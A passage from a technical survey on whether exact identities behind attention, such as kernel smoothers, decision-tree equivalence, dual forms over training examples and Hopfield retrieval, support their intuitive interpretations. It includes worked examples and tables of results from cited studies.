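| 3 | The weight depends only on distance and falls as distance grows | KernelICL with a Gaussian kernel; the forester's smoother |

In a transformer head, queries and keys can be rescaled separately, which makes closeness between them ambiguous. Level 2 removes this freedom by using a shared embedding, so identical rows map to the same point and any rescaling affects queries and keys alike. TabICL alone does not provide a shared embedding, because its last stage treats labelled rows and new rows differently. KernelICL therefore passes the labelled rows through that stage a second time, as if they were new, and uses the resulting embeddings as keys.

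The developers tested KernelICL on 55 datasets, each with two possible labels and between 645 and 109,099 rows. To measure how many rows a person would have to inspect, they used the perplexity of the weights, exp(−Σᵢ wᵢ log wᵢ). It equals k when k rows share the weight equally, and is about 2.2 for weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Relative perplexity is this value divided by the number of labelled rows. The table gives averages in per cent.

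| Kernel | Accuracy, shared embedding | Accuracy, separate embeddings | Relative perplexity, shared | Relative perplexity, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 82.87 | 82.44 | 28.63 | 40.59 |
| Dot product | 82.88 | 82.79 | 28.81 | 47.35 |
| Nearest neighbours | 82.79 | 82.52 | 11.89 | 16.57 |

A version trained in the same way but with an ordinary network at the end reached 82.91 per cent, so the explicit average barely reduces accuracy. The original TabICL scored 83.05 per cent. Sharing the embedding improved accuracy and perplexity for every kernel.

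At a relative perplexity of 28.63 per cent, the weight in a table of 4,096 rows is as spread out as if about 1,170 rows shared it equally, which is too many patients for a doctor to read through. A user can narrow the kernel to exactly five neighbours, which lowers relative perplexity to 0.28 per cent but also lowers accuracy to 81.28 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that the learned closeness is meaningful. On a diabetes dataset, KernelICL with five neighbours classified 75.3 per cent of 154 patients correctly, compared with 68.8 per cent for five neighbours chosen by ordinary distance. Its neighbours resembled the new patient particularly in blood glucose and body mass index, the main risk factors in the medical literature.

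The classical reading makes a stronger claim, that a row's weight is the effect of its label on the prediction. KernelICL doesn't fully satisfy that, because TabICL's last stage computes every embedding from all the labelled rows and their labels. Suppose that somebody corrects the label of row i from 0 to 1, and that the weights change from wⱼ to wⱼ′ as a result. The prediction then changes by

wᵢ′ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wⱼ′ − wⱼ)yⱼ

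which is guaranteed to equal wᵢ only if the weights stay the same. Take three rows with labels 1, 0 and 0 and weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so that the prediction is 0.5. With fixed weights, changing the third label to 1 would raise it to 0.7. If the new label also shifts the weights to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, the prediction is only 0.55. The same problem arises in robust smoothing, where the weights depend on the heights.

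Shared embeddings don't solve this, and they add a complication. A labelled row that goes through the last stage a second time can attend to its own labelled copy, so its embedding may contain its own label. Two rows may then have similar embeddings because the model already predicts the same label for both. In that case, much of the decision takes place before the average, and the weights reflect the result.

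The size of the indirect effect remains an empirical question. *TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar effect in two related models, TabICLv2 and TabDPT. Removing one of 4,096 labelled rows changed the embeddings of the others by about 0.5 per cent of their length, and by less in larger tables. Even a small shift in every embedding could matter as much as the removed row's own label, because a single row has little weight. If 1,170 rows share the weight equally, each has less than 0.1 per cent. The measured embeddings also came from an earlier stage than the one KernelICL uses, and the shift may differ at that later stage.

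They fitted a simple regression to the embeddings and used the approximation to estimate each row's influence with the embeddings held fixed. They then compared these estimates with what happened when they removed rows and reran the model. For TabICLv2, the rank correlation was 0.67 when they scored a row by its influence on its own predicted label, but 0.33 when they scored it by its influence on other rows. The regression accounts for some of the disagreement, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the changing embeddings. But the correlations are low enough that it would be unsafe to assume the effect is negligible in KernelICL.

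The image classifier in *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification* (Wang and Sabuncu, 2022) avoids the problem. It also ends in a kernel average of labels, but it embeds each image separately, so removing one labelled image leaves the other embeddings unchanged and the forester's deletion formula is exact. If the correct class has a probability of 0.6, removing an image of that class with a weight of 0.2 lowers the probability to (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5. Removing an image of another class with the same weight instead raises it to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The user can therefore see which labelled images help or harm a prediction without rerunning the model.

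With one standard network and all the training images in the average, this classifier made fewer errors than an ordinary one on three of five datasets and slightly more on the other two. On types of aircraft, its error rate was 39.9 per cent, against 49.4 per cent for the ordinary classifier. The formula applies to removing an image from the average after training. It does not cover retraining the network without that image, which could change every embedding, just as removing a tree could change the forester's choice of bandwidth.

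Researchers can also find a kernel average in a tabular model that nobody designed to have one. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examines TabPFNv2, a transformer for tables with an ordinary final network. In layer 9, an attention-weighted vote over the labels had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's predicted probabilities. Making that layer's attention uniform reduced accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always predicting the most common label. Han and colleagues ran no such test on GPT-J. The drop in accuracy shows that TabPFNv2 needs the pattern of attention in layer 9, but researchers would have to change individual labels to show that each row counts in proportion to its weight.

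### Why not measure importance directly?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, think the effort to rescue attention as an explanation is misplaced. In their view, most people who look at attention weights are developers who want to know which input words mattered most to a prediction. Saliency methods exist for that purpose. They follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle, where the vectors already mix information from different words. Researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients, and Bastings and Filippova ask why they don't just use the gradients.

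The argument is very strong against raw attention weights, and the evidence since 2020 has mostly supported it. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which presents a newer gradient-based method, still warns that attention scores can mislead because they don't directly measure an input's causal influence. Calibrated weights are harder to dismiss because their meaning comes from ablation, which Bastings and Filippova count as a saliency method. AT2 is useful in place of ablation because it predicts nearly the same results with much less computation.

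Bastings and Filippova considered how much computation the methods need and thought the difference unimportant. Attention weights need only a forward pass, the ordinary run of the model from input to output. A gradient also needs a backward pass, which they called "still extremely efficient". That was reasonable for the small classifiers in the debate. The differences are bigger for large language models, as the table shows for a newly generated response.

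| Method | Additional cost per response |
|---|---|
| Attention, averaged or calibrated with AT2 | less than half a forward pass |
| Gradient | at least one backward pass |
| AttnLRP | one backward pass for each token explained |
| Direct ablation | 32 or more forward passes |
| Leaving out each word in turn | one forward pass per word |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found AT2 more than eight times faster than a backward pass on Llama-3.1-8B, even when they had to recompute the attention weights. AttnLRP, a newer saliency method, passes relevance back from the output through each layer. It needs more compute for longer responses, as *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) notes. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls attribution for large language models largely an open problem, partly because gradients take so much compute in models with a trillion parameters.

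Fitting AT2's coefficients takes about 64,000 forward passes up front, as many as running 32 ablations on each of 2,000 responses. Someone who wants to explain only a handful of responses is therefore better off running the ablations, as Bastings and Filippova advise. A company that attaches sources to every answer its model gives would soon save more compute with AT2 than the fitting used.

AT2 was consistently more accurate than both a gradient method and the plain average, but that comparison used a weak form of saliency. Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity, how much the output would change if an input changed, from saliency, how much the input contributes as it stands. In the forester's problem, tree C has a sensitivity of 0.1 and contributes 0.1 × 40 = 4 metres. The length of a gradient measures only sensitivity, and Kobayashi and colleagues observe that it has the same flaw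 as an attention weight, since both ignore the size of what they multiply. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used gradient lengths and did not test gradients multiplied by the input, or integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared contribution weights only with other attention-based measures, so it is unknown how those weights would compare with any saliency method.

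More elaborate saliency methods don't necessarily do better. Benihaddadene and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the labelled rows of a table in TabDPT, and the scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.20 with the effects of removing rows. Their own estimate, which holds the embeddings fixed, reached 0.79 and was at least a hundred times faster. Bastings and Filippova concede that some saliency methods are unreliable. A developer who prefers gradients to attention weights therefore has to check them against ablations too.

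## Other exact identities put to the same test

The gap between the formula for attention and its interpretation could be peculiar to attention, so this section examines other exact identities with attractive interpretations. A neural network can be rewritten as a decision tree, a trained layer as a memory of its training examples, and attention itself as a step in a model of associative memory.

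### A network as a decision tree

A decision tree makes a prediction by putting a case through a series of tests. A tree that predicts diabetes might first test whether a patient's blood glucose is above some threshold, then whether the patient is over 50. Anyone can follow a patient's path through the tree and state the reasons for the prediction.

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, showed that any network with piecewise-linear activations computes exactly the same function as some decision tree. The most common activation of this kind, ReLU, passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Each hidden unit therefore acts as a yes-or-no test of whether its input is positive. For example, in a network with one input x and the output ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(1 − x), the two hidden units test whether x > 0 and whether x < 1.

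| Is x above 0? | Is x below 1? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 2 − x |
| yes | no | x |
| no | yes | 2 − 2x |
| no | no | cannot occur |

The same thing works for larger networks. If W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of two layers, then

W₂ ReLU(W₁x) = W₂A₁W₁x

where A₁ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Once we know which units in the first layer are on, the input to every unit in the second layer is a linear function of x, so the next test is whether that function is positive. At the end of each path, the output is a linear formula in x.

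People find decision trees readable because the trees they look at are small. The tree equivalent to a neural network doubles with every hidden unit, so the equivalence does not by itself show that neural networks are "interpretable by design", as Aytekin concluded in the first version of the paper. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) works through a network with hidden layers of two and three units, whose tree has 4 branches after the first layer and 32 after the second. Ten hidden units give 1,024 branches, and twenty give over a million. Aytekin acknowledges that a single layer of 64 units gives 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 billion billion, which is intractable.

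Aytekin responds by pruning branches that no input can reach, like the last row of the table. The tree for a small network trained to compute y = x² has 16 branches, and pruning leaves 5. Pruning is unusually effective here because the network has only one input. With one input, each unit in a first layer switches at a single point, so 64 units divide the line into at most 65 pieces. With two inputs, 64 units can produce 2,081 regions, and with ten inputs about 184 billion. One could also drop every branch that no training example reaches, but the tree might no longer match the network on new cases.

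Even a single path is hard to read, because it contains one test for every hidden unit, and each test compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold. A small classifier of handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 800 units each, would apply 1,600 tests to each image, each combining up to 784 pixels.

Monke and colleagues extend the conversion to more kinds of network and make it much more efficient, though image tasks can still be too large for it. Because the exact trees may be too complex to understand, they use them to calculate the importance of each input feature. LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods, gave different results, and the differences grew in more complex cases. Monke and colleagues note that "importance" has several meanings, so the comparison may favour their own method.

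The linear formula at the end of a path carries over exactly. In the example, the output at x = 0.5 follows the formula 2 − x, so raising x by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.1. But an ordinary gradient gives the same coefficients, so we don't need the tree to find them.

The identity is also useful in the other direction. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, used M neurons to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, in which each test combines several inputs. The exponential growth that makes a network's tree unreadable is an advantage here. This representation let them train such trees with methods developed for neural networks, and the resulting trees predicted the properties of molecules better than trees trained in other ways.

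### A trained layer as attention over its training examples

Another identity dates from 1964, the same year as the kernel smoother. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) credits it to Aizerman and colleagues and restates it in terms of attention.

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. Suppose that at training step t the layer's input is xₜ. Gradient descent changes W by a small multiple of the gradient of the error, and for a linear layer this change is always a column vector times a row vector, eₜxₜᵀ. Here eₜ is the error signal, which is the learning rate times the direction in which the layer's output should move to reduce the error. After T steps, the weights are the starting weights W₀ plus all the changes:

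W = W₀ + Σₜ eₜxₜᵀ

For a new input x, the layer's output is therefore

Wx = W₀x + Σₜ eₜ(xₜ·x)

The sum is attention without the softmax. The new input is the query, the training inputs are the keys, the error signals are the values, and the score of each example is the dot product xₜ·x. Scores can be negative and needn't add up to one, so this is not a kernel smoother. The sum still suggests a similar interpretation, that a high score means the network relies on that training example.

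If an example mattered, leaving it out of training should change the output. But the error signals depend on one another. An example the network already handles well produces almost no error signal, and whether the network handles it well depends on the earlier examples.

Suppose a layer has a single weight, which starts at 0, and trains on two identical examples with input 1 and target 1. Each step moves the output halfway to the target. The first step raises the weight to 0.5 and the second to 0.75, so the output for a new input of 1 is 0.75.

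| Example | Score | Term in the sum | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Second | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without the first example, the second would have raised the weight from 0 to 0.5, making up for half of what the first contributed. If each step moved the output all the way to the target, the first example would contribute the entire output, yet leaving it out would not change the output.

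In general, leaving out example s changes the output by

eₛ(xₛ·x) + Σₜ₍ₜ>ₛ₎ (eₜ − eₜ′)(xₜ·x)

where eₜ′ is the error signal that example t would have produced without example s. The forester's heights were recorded independently, so removing one tree left the others' heights alone. Here every later "height" can change. In a network with several layers, the inputs xₜ to the upper layers change as well, because the lower layers train differently.

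The second sum is empty for the last example, so that example's term in the formula is exactly the effect of leaving it out. The same is true of a whole final stretch of training if we remove it from every layer at once. Irie and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and then on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothes. Accuracy on the digits fell from 97 to 45 per cent. They point out that masking the clothing examples in the sum would restore the earlier performance. They are right, because masking restores the earlier weights. In one case, the network mistook a handwritten 1 for a 3, and the examples with the highest total score in the last layer were dresses, which are class 3 in Fashion-MNIST.

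Their main experiment used only the digits. They recorded every input to every layer over 3,000 training steps, which gave 384,000 entries per layer, and then scored those entries for each test image. The highest-scoring entries often came from the wrong class, even when the network classified the image correctly. For a test image of a 6, some images of 0 scored at least as high as every 6. One 0 repeatedly ranked in the top three across different experiments. They presume this is because it overlaps with so many other digits. Long keys have a similar advantage in attention.

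Adding up the scores for each class gave a clearer result. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the class with the highest total matched the network's prediction.

| Layer | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 75.1 | 49.5 |
| Middle | 78.8 | 52.9 |
| Output | 84.7 | 60.1 |

These figures are far above the 10 per cent expected by chance, but they are weaker evidence about the network than they seem. In the input layer, the scores are dot products between raw images, so they don't depend on anything the network learned. Comparing pixels is therefore enough to match three quarters of the network's correct predictions. The later layers improve on this by up to ten percentage points.

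The totals also leave out the error signals. With the usual training objective for classification, an image of a 0 pushes the network towards answering 0 and away from answering 6, so a high-scoring 0 may count against a prediction of 6. If the network already recognised that 0 with confidence, the image contributes almost nothing, even if its score is high. Irie and colleagues tried weighting the scores by the length of the error signals and found no consistent trend, probably because length does not capture direction. They acknowledge that using only the scores is a limitation and note that heat maps of ordinary attention share it.

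They also trained a small language model on Wikipedia text. For a passage about a warship, the three highest-scoring training passages were also about warships and had similar wording. A similarly worded sentence about a singer was not among the top passages. In the examples they display, the scores evidently track meaning as well as sentence structure. Finding out whether the model would have predicted anything different without those warship passages would require training it again without them.

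### The same identity read backwards

The algebra also lets us rewrite linear attention, which has no softmax, as gradient descent. Some researchers have used this to suggest that a language model given examples in a prompt is in effect training itself on them. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) objects that such accounts leave the loss function and the dataset unspecified. This is a serious gap because any value vector vₜ is the error signal for some loss, for instance −vₜ·(Wkₜ) with a learning rate of 1. Calling linear attention "gradient descent" therefore doesn't tell us what the model is learning unless someone also shows that the loss is a sensible one.

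Some recent designs do train while they run. A test-time training layer contains a small network. For each token, the layer updates this network by gradient descent to map the token's key to its value, then feeds the query through the updated network. This process has been described as storing key-value pairs and retrieving them later.

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, proved that a broad class of these layers computes a form of linear attention, provided the small network ends in a linear layer without a bias. They also tested the storage interpretation in two ways. They retrained models with the gradient reversed, so that each update made the stored pairs less accurate. In a separate test, they used the keys in place of the queries.

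| Version | Language model, perplexity (lower is better) | New views of a scene, PSNR (higher is better) | Image classification, accuracy in % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34 |
| Reversed gradient | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61 |
| Keys used as queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18 |

Neither change did noticeable harm. Reversing the gradient doesn't matter because, in the linear attention form, it changes the sign of the values, and the matrix that produces them can learn the opposite sign. It is hard to describe a layer as a memory for its stored pairs if it works equally well when it is trained to get them wrong.

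Liu and colleagues also found that taking more gradient steps at run time made the stored pairs more accurate but made the models perform worse. This result is weaker evidence, because the models had been trained with fewer steps and the rest of the network may not have been adapted to the change. The other two results are strong evidence that good performance doesn't require storage and retrieval, even though the layer's equations describe exactly that. The proof also let them simplify the layers and calculate their output in parallel, up to four times faster.

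### Attention as the recall of a stored pattern

John Hopfield's model of memory recovers a stored pattern from a damaged copy. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) simulates a network of 400 two-state units that stores 18 random patterns. When the network starts from one of these patterns with 28 per cent of the units flipped, it settles back into the original. Every step lowers a quantity called the energy, and the stored patterns are local minima of that energy.

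Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, built a version for patterns made of ordinary numbers. If the stored patterns are x₁, …, x_N and the current state is ξ, the energy is, up to a constant,

E(ξ) = ½‖ξ‖² − (1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ·ξ)

Its gradient is ξ − Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ, where the pᵢ are the softmax of the scores β xᵢ·ξ. The gradient is zero when the state equals its own weighted average of the patterns, so the network repeatedly replaces the state with that average:

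ξ_new = Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ

If the query is the state, the keys are the patterns and β = 1/√d, then the pᵢ are exactly the attention weights. The update averages the keys themselves, as if the forester estimated a tree's age from the ages of similar trees.

A transformer averages values, so Ramsauer and colleagues multiply the result of the Hopfield update by a further matrix, which makes every value a linear function of its key. They then replace this with the transformer's separate value matrix. This matters because a value computed separately can contain information that its key lacks. Dehghani explains that the match is exact when the keys and values are both the stored patterns. With separate values, the head still uses a softmax for lookup, but its output need not be a resting point of the energy. A transformer also passes its vectors through a stack of different layers, whereas a Hopfield network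 repeats one update until it settles.

Whether an update retrieves a pattern depends on how well the patterns are separated for a given β. Suppose the stored patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the state is a slightly damaged copy of the first, (0.9, 0.1). If β is 10, the first pattern gets a weight of 0.9997 and one update restores it almost perfectly. If β is 1, its weight is only 0.69, and the same formula no longer works as a memory. The first update gives (0.69, 0.31), the next gives about (0.59, 0.41), and the state drifts towards (0.5, 0.5), the average of the two patterns.

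Ramsauer and colleagues define the separation of a pattern as

Δᵢ = xᵢ·xᵢ − max xᵢ·xⱼ, taken over all other patterns j

and prove that the retrieval error shrinks exponentially as the separation grows. Their result on the number of patterns a network can store assumes that all patterns have the same length. Unequal lengths can make the separation negative. For the short key (1, 0) and the long key (3, 0) from the earlier example, the short key's separation is 1 − 3 = −2. A query identical to the short key moves towards the long one, so the network can't recall the short key even from a perfect copy.

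"Hopfield Networks is All You Need" distinguishes three places where the updates can settle: close to a single pattern, at an average over a group of similar patterns (a metastable state), or at an average over all patterns. To see which best describes trained heads, it counts the fewest tokens needed to make up 90 per cent of a BERT head's attention in texts of 512 tokens.

| Tokens needed for 90% of the weight | Where such heads are common |
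|---|---|
| More than 256 | First layers |
| 65 to 256 | Layers 3 to 5 |
| 17 to 64 | Last layers |
| 16 or fewer | Layers 6 to 8 |

Most heads average over many tokens, so few of them retrieve a single stored pattern. Ramsauer and colleagues suggest replacing the broadest heads with fixed averages that depend only on position. This would reduce the learned numbers that set a head's weights from 98,304 to 1,024. A head that could be replaced this way is not retrieving anything based on content.

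They describe most heads as being in metastable states, but their count comes from the weights of a single update. In the example with β = 1, the weights after one update are 0.69 and 0.31, but the state is still moving toward an even split. To show that a head is in a metastable state, one would have to repeat its update and see where the state settles.

A concentrated head may not be retrieving anything either. A head that puts 95 per cent of its weight on an attention sink needs only one token to reach 90 per cent, so it would count as the clearest case of retrieval while adding almost nothing to the output. This may have happened in BERT. Its most concentrated heads are in the middle layers, where heads also attend heavily to the token that separates sentences. When Ramsauer and colleagues trained a smaller BERT, heads in the middle layers often became concentrated after 9,000 to 10,000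 steps, just as the model's error dropped sharply. They left open whether the change was useful or a harmful side effect.

Retrieval therefore fairly describes a head that gives nearly all its weight to one position because of what that position contains, and whose value there passes on useful information about it. The description fits even better when people build the memory themselves. In one of the layers that Ramsauer and colleagues designed, the stored patterns are training examples, with the inputs as keys and the labels as values. The output is then a weighted average of known labels, as in the forester's smoother.

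Later work has moved away from pure retrieval. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (2025) studies a task in which a model cleans up a noisy item using the other items in its prompt. It maps the trained attention layers back to associative memory networks, but presents the task as inference that goes beyond recalling a stored item. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) treats attention as a limiting case of a more general Hopfield network. It uses the general version to build a new attention layer that shares scores between layers and makes the vectors at different positions less prone to becoming alike. Like the attention rules taken from regression, such a design can succeed whether or not ordinary heads work as memories.

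### What the cases have in common

| Identity | Attractive interpretation | What it depends on | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and decision tree | A few simple tests explain each decision | Short paths and simple tests | Networks with very few units and inputs |
| Trained layer and attention over examples | High-scoring examples mattered most | Error signals that don't depend on other examples | The last steps of training, if we include the error signals |
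| Attention and Hopfield update | The output is a stored pattern | Well-separated keys, and values that match them | Some heads, and memories that people build on purpose |

Each of these interpretations, like the classical reading of attention, relies on a property that the formula doesn't guarantee. The formula for a decision tree doesn't limit the tree's size. A sum over training examples remains correct however strongly their error signals depend on one another. A softmax average is a Hopfield update whether it recalls one pattern or a blend of all of them.

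The property is easier to check for in some cases than in others. For the decision tree, counting hidden units and inputs is usually enough. For the training examples, the algebra shows that a score can't be the effect of leaving an example out, though only retraining shows how large the difference is. Checking the Hopfield interpretation requires measurements on each head, which makes it the most similar to the classical reading of attention. It is also the easiest to mistake for a mathematical result, because there are theorems about when retrieval works, but a trained head may not meet their conditions.
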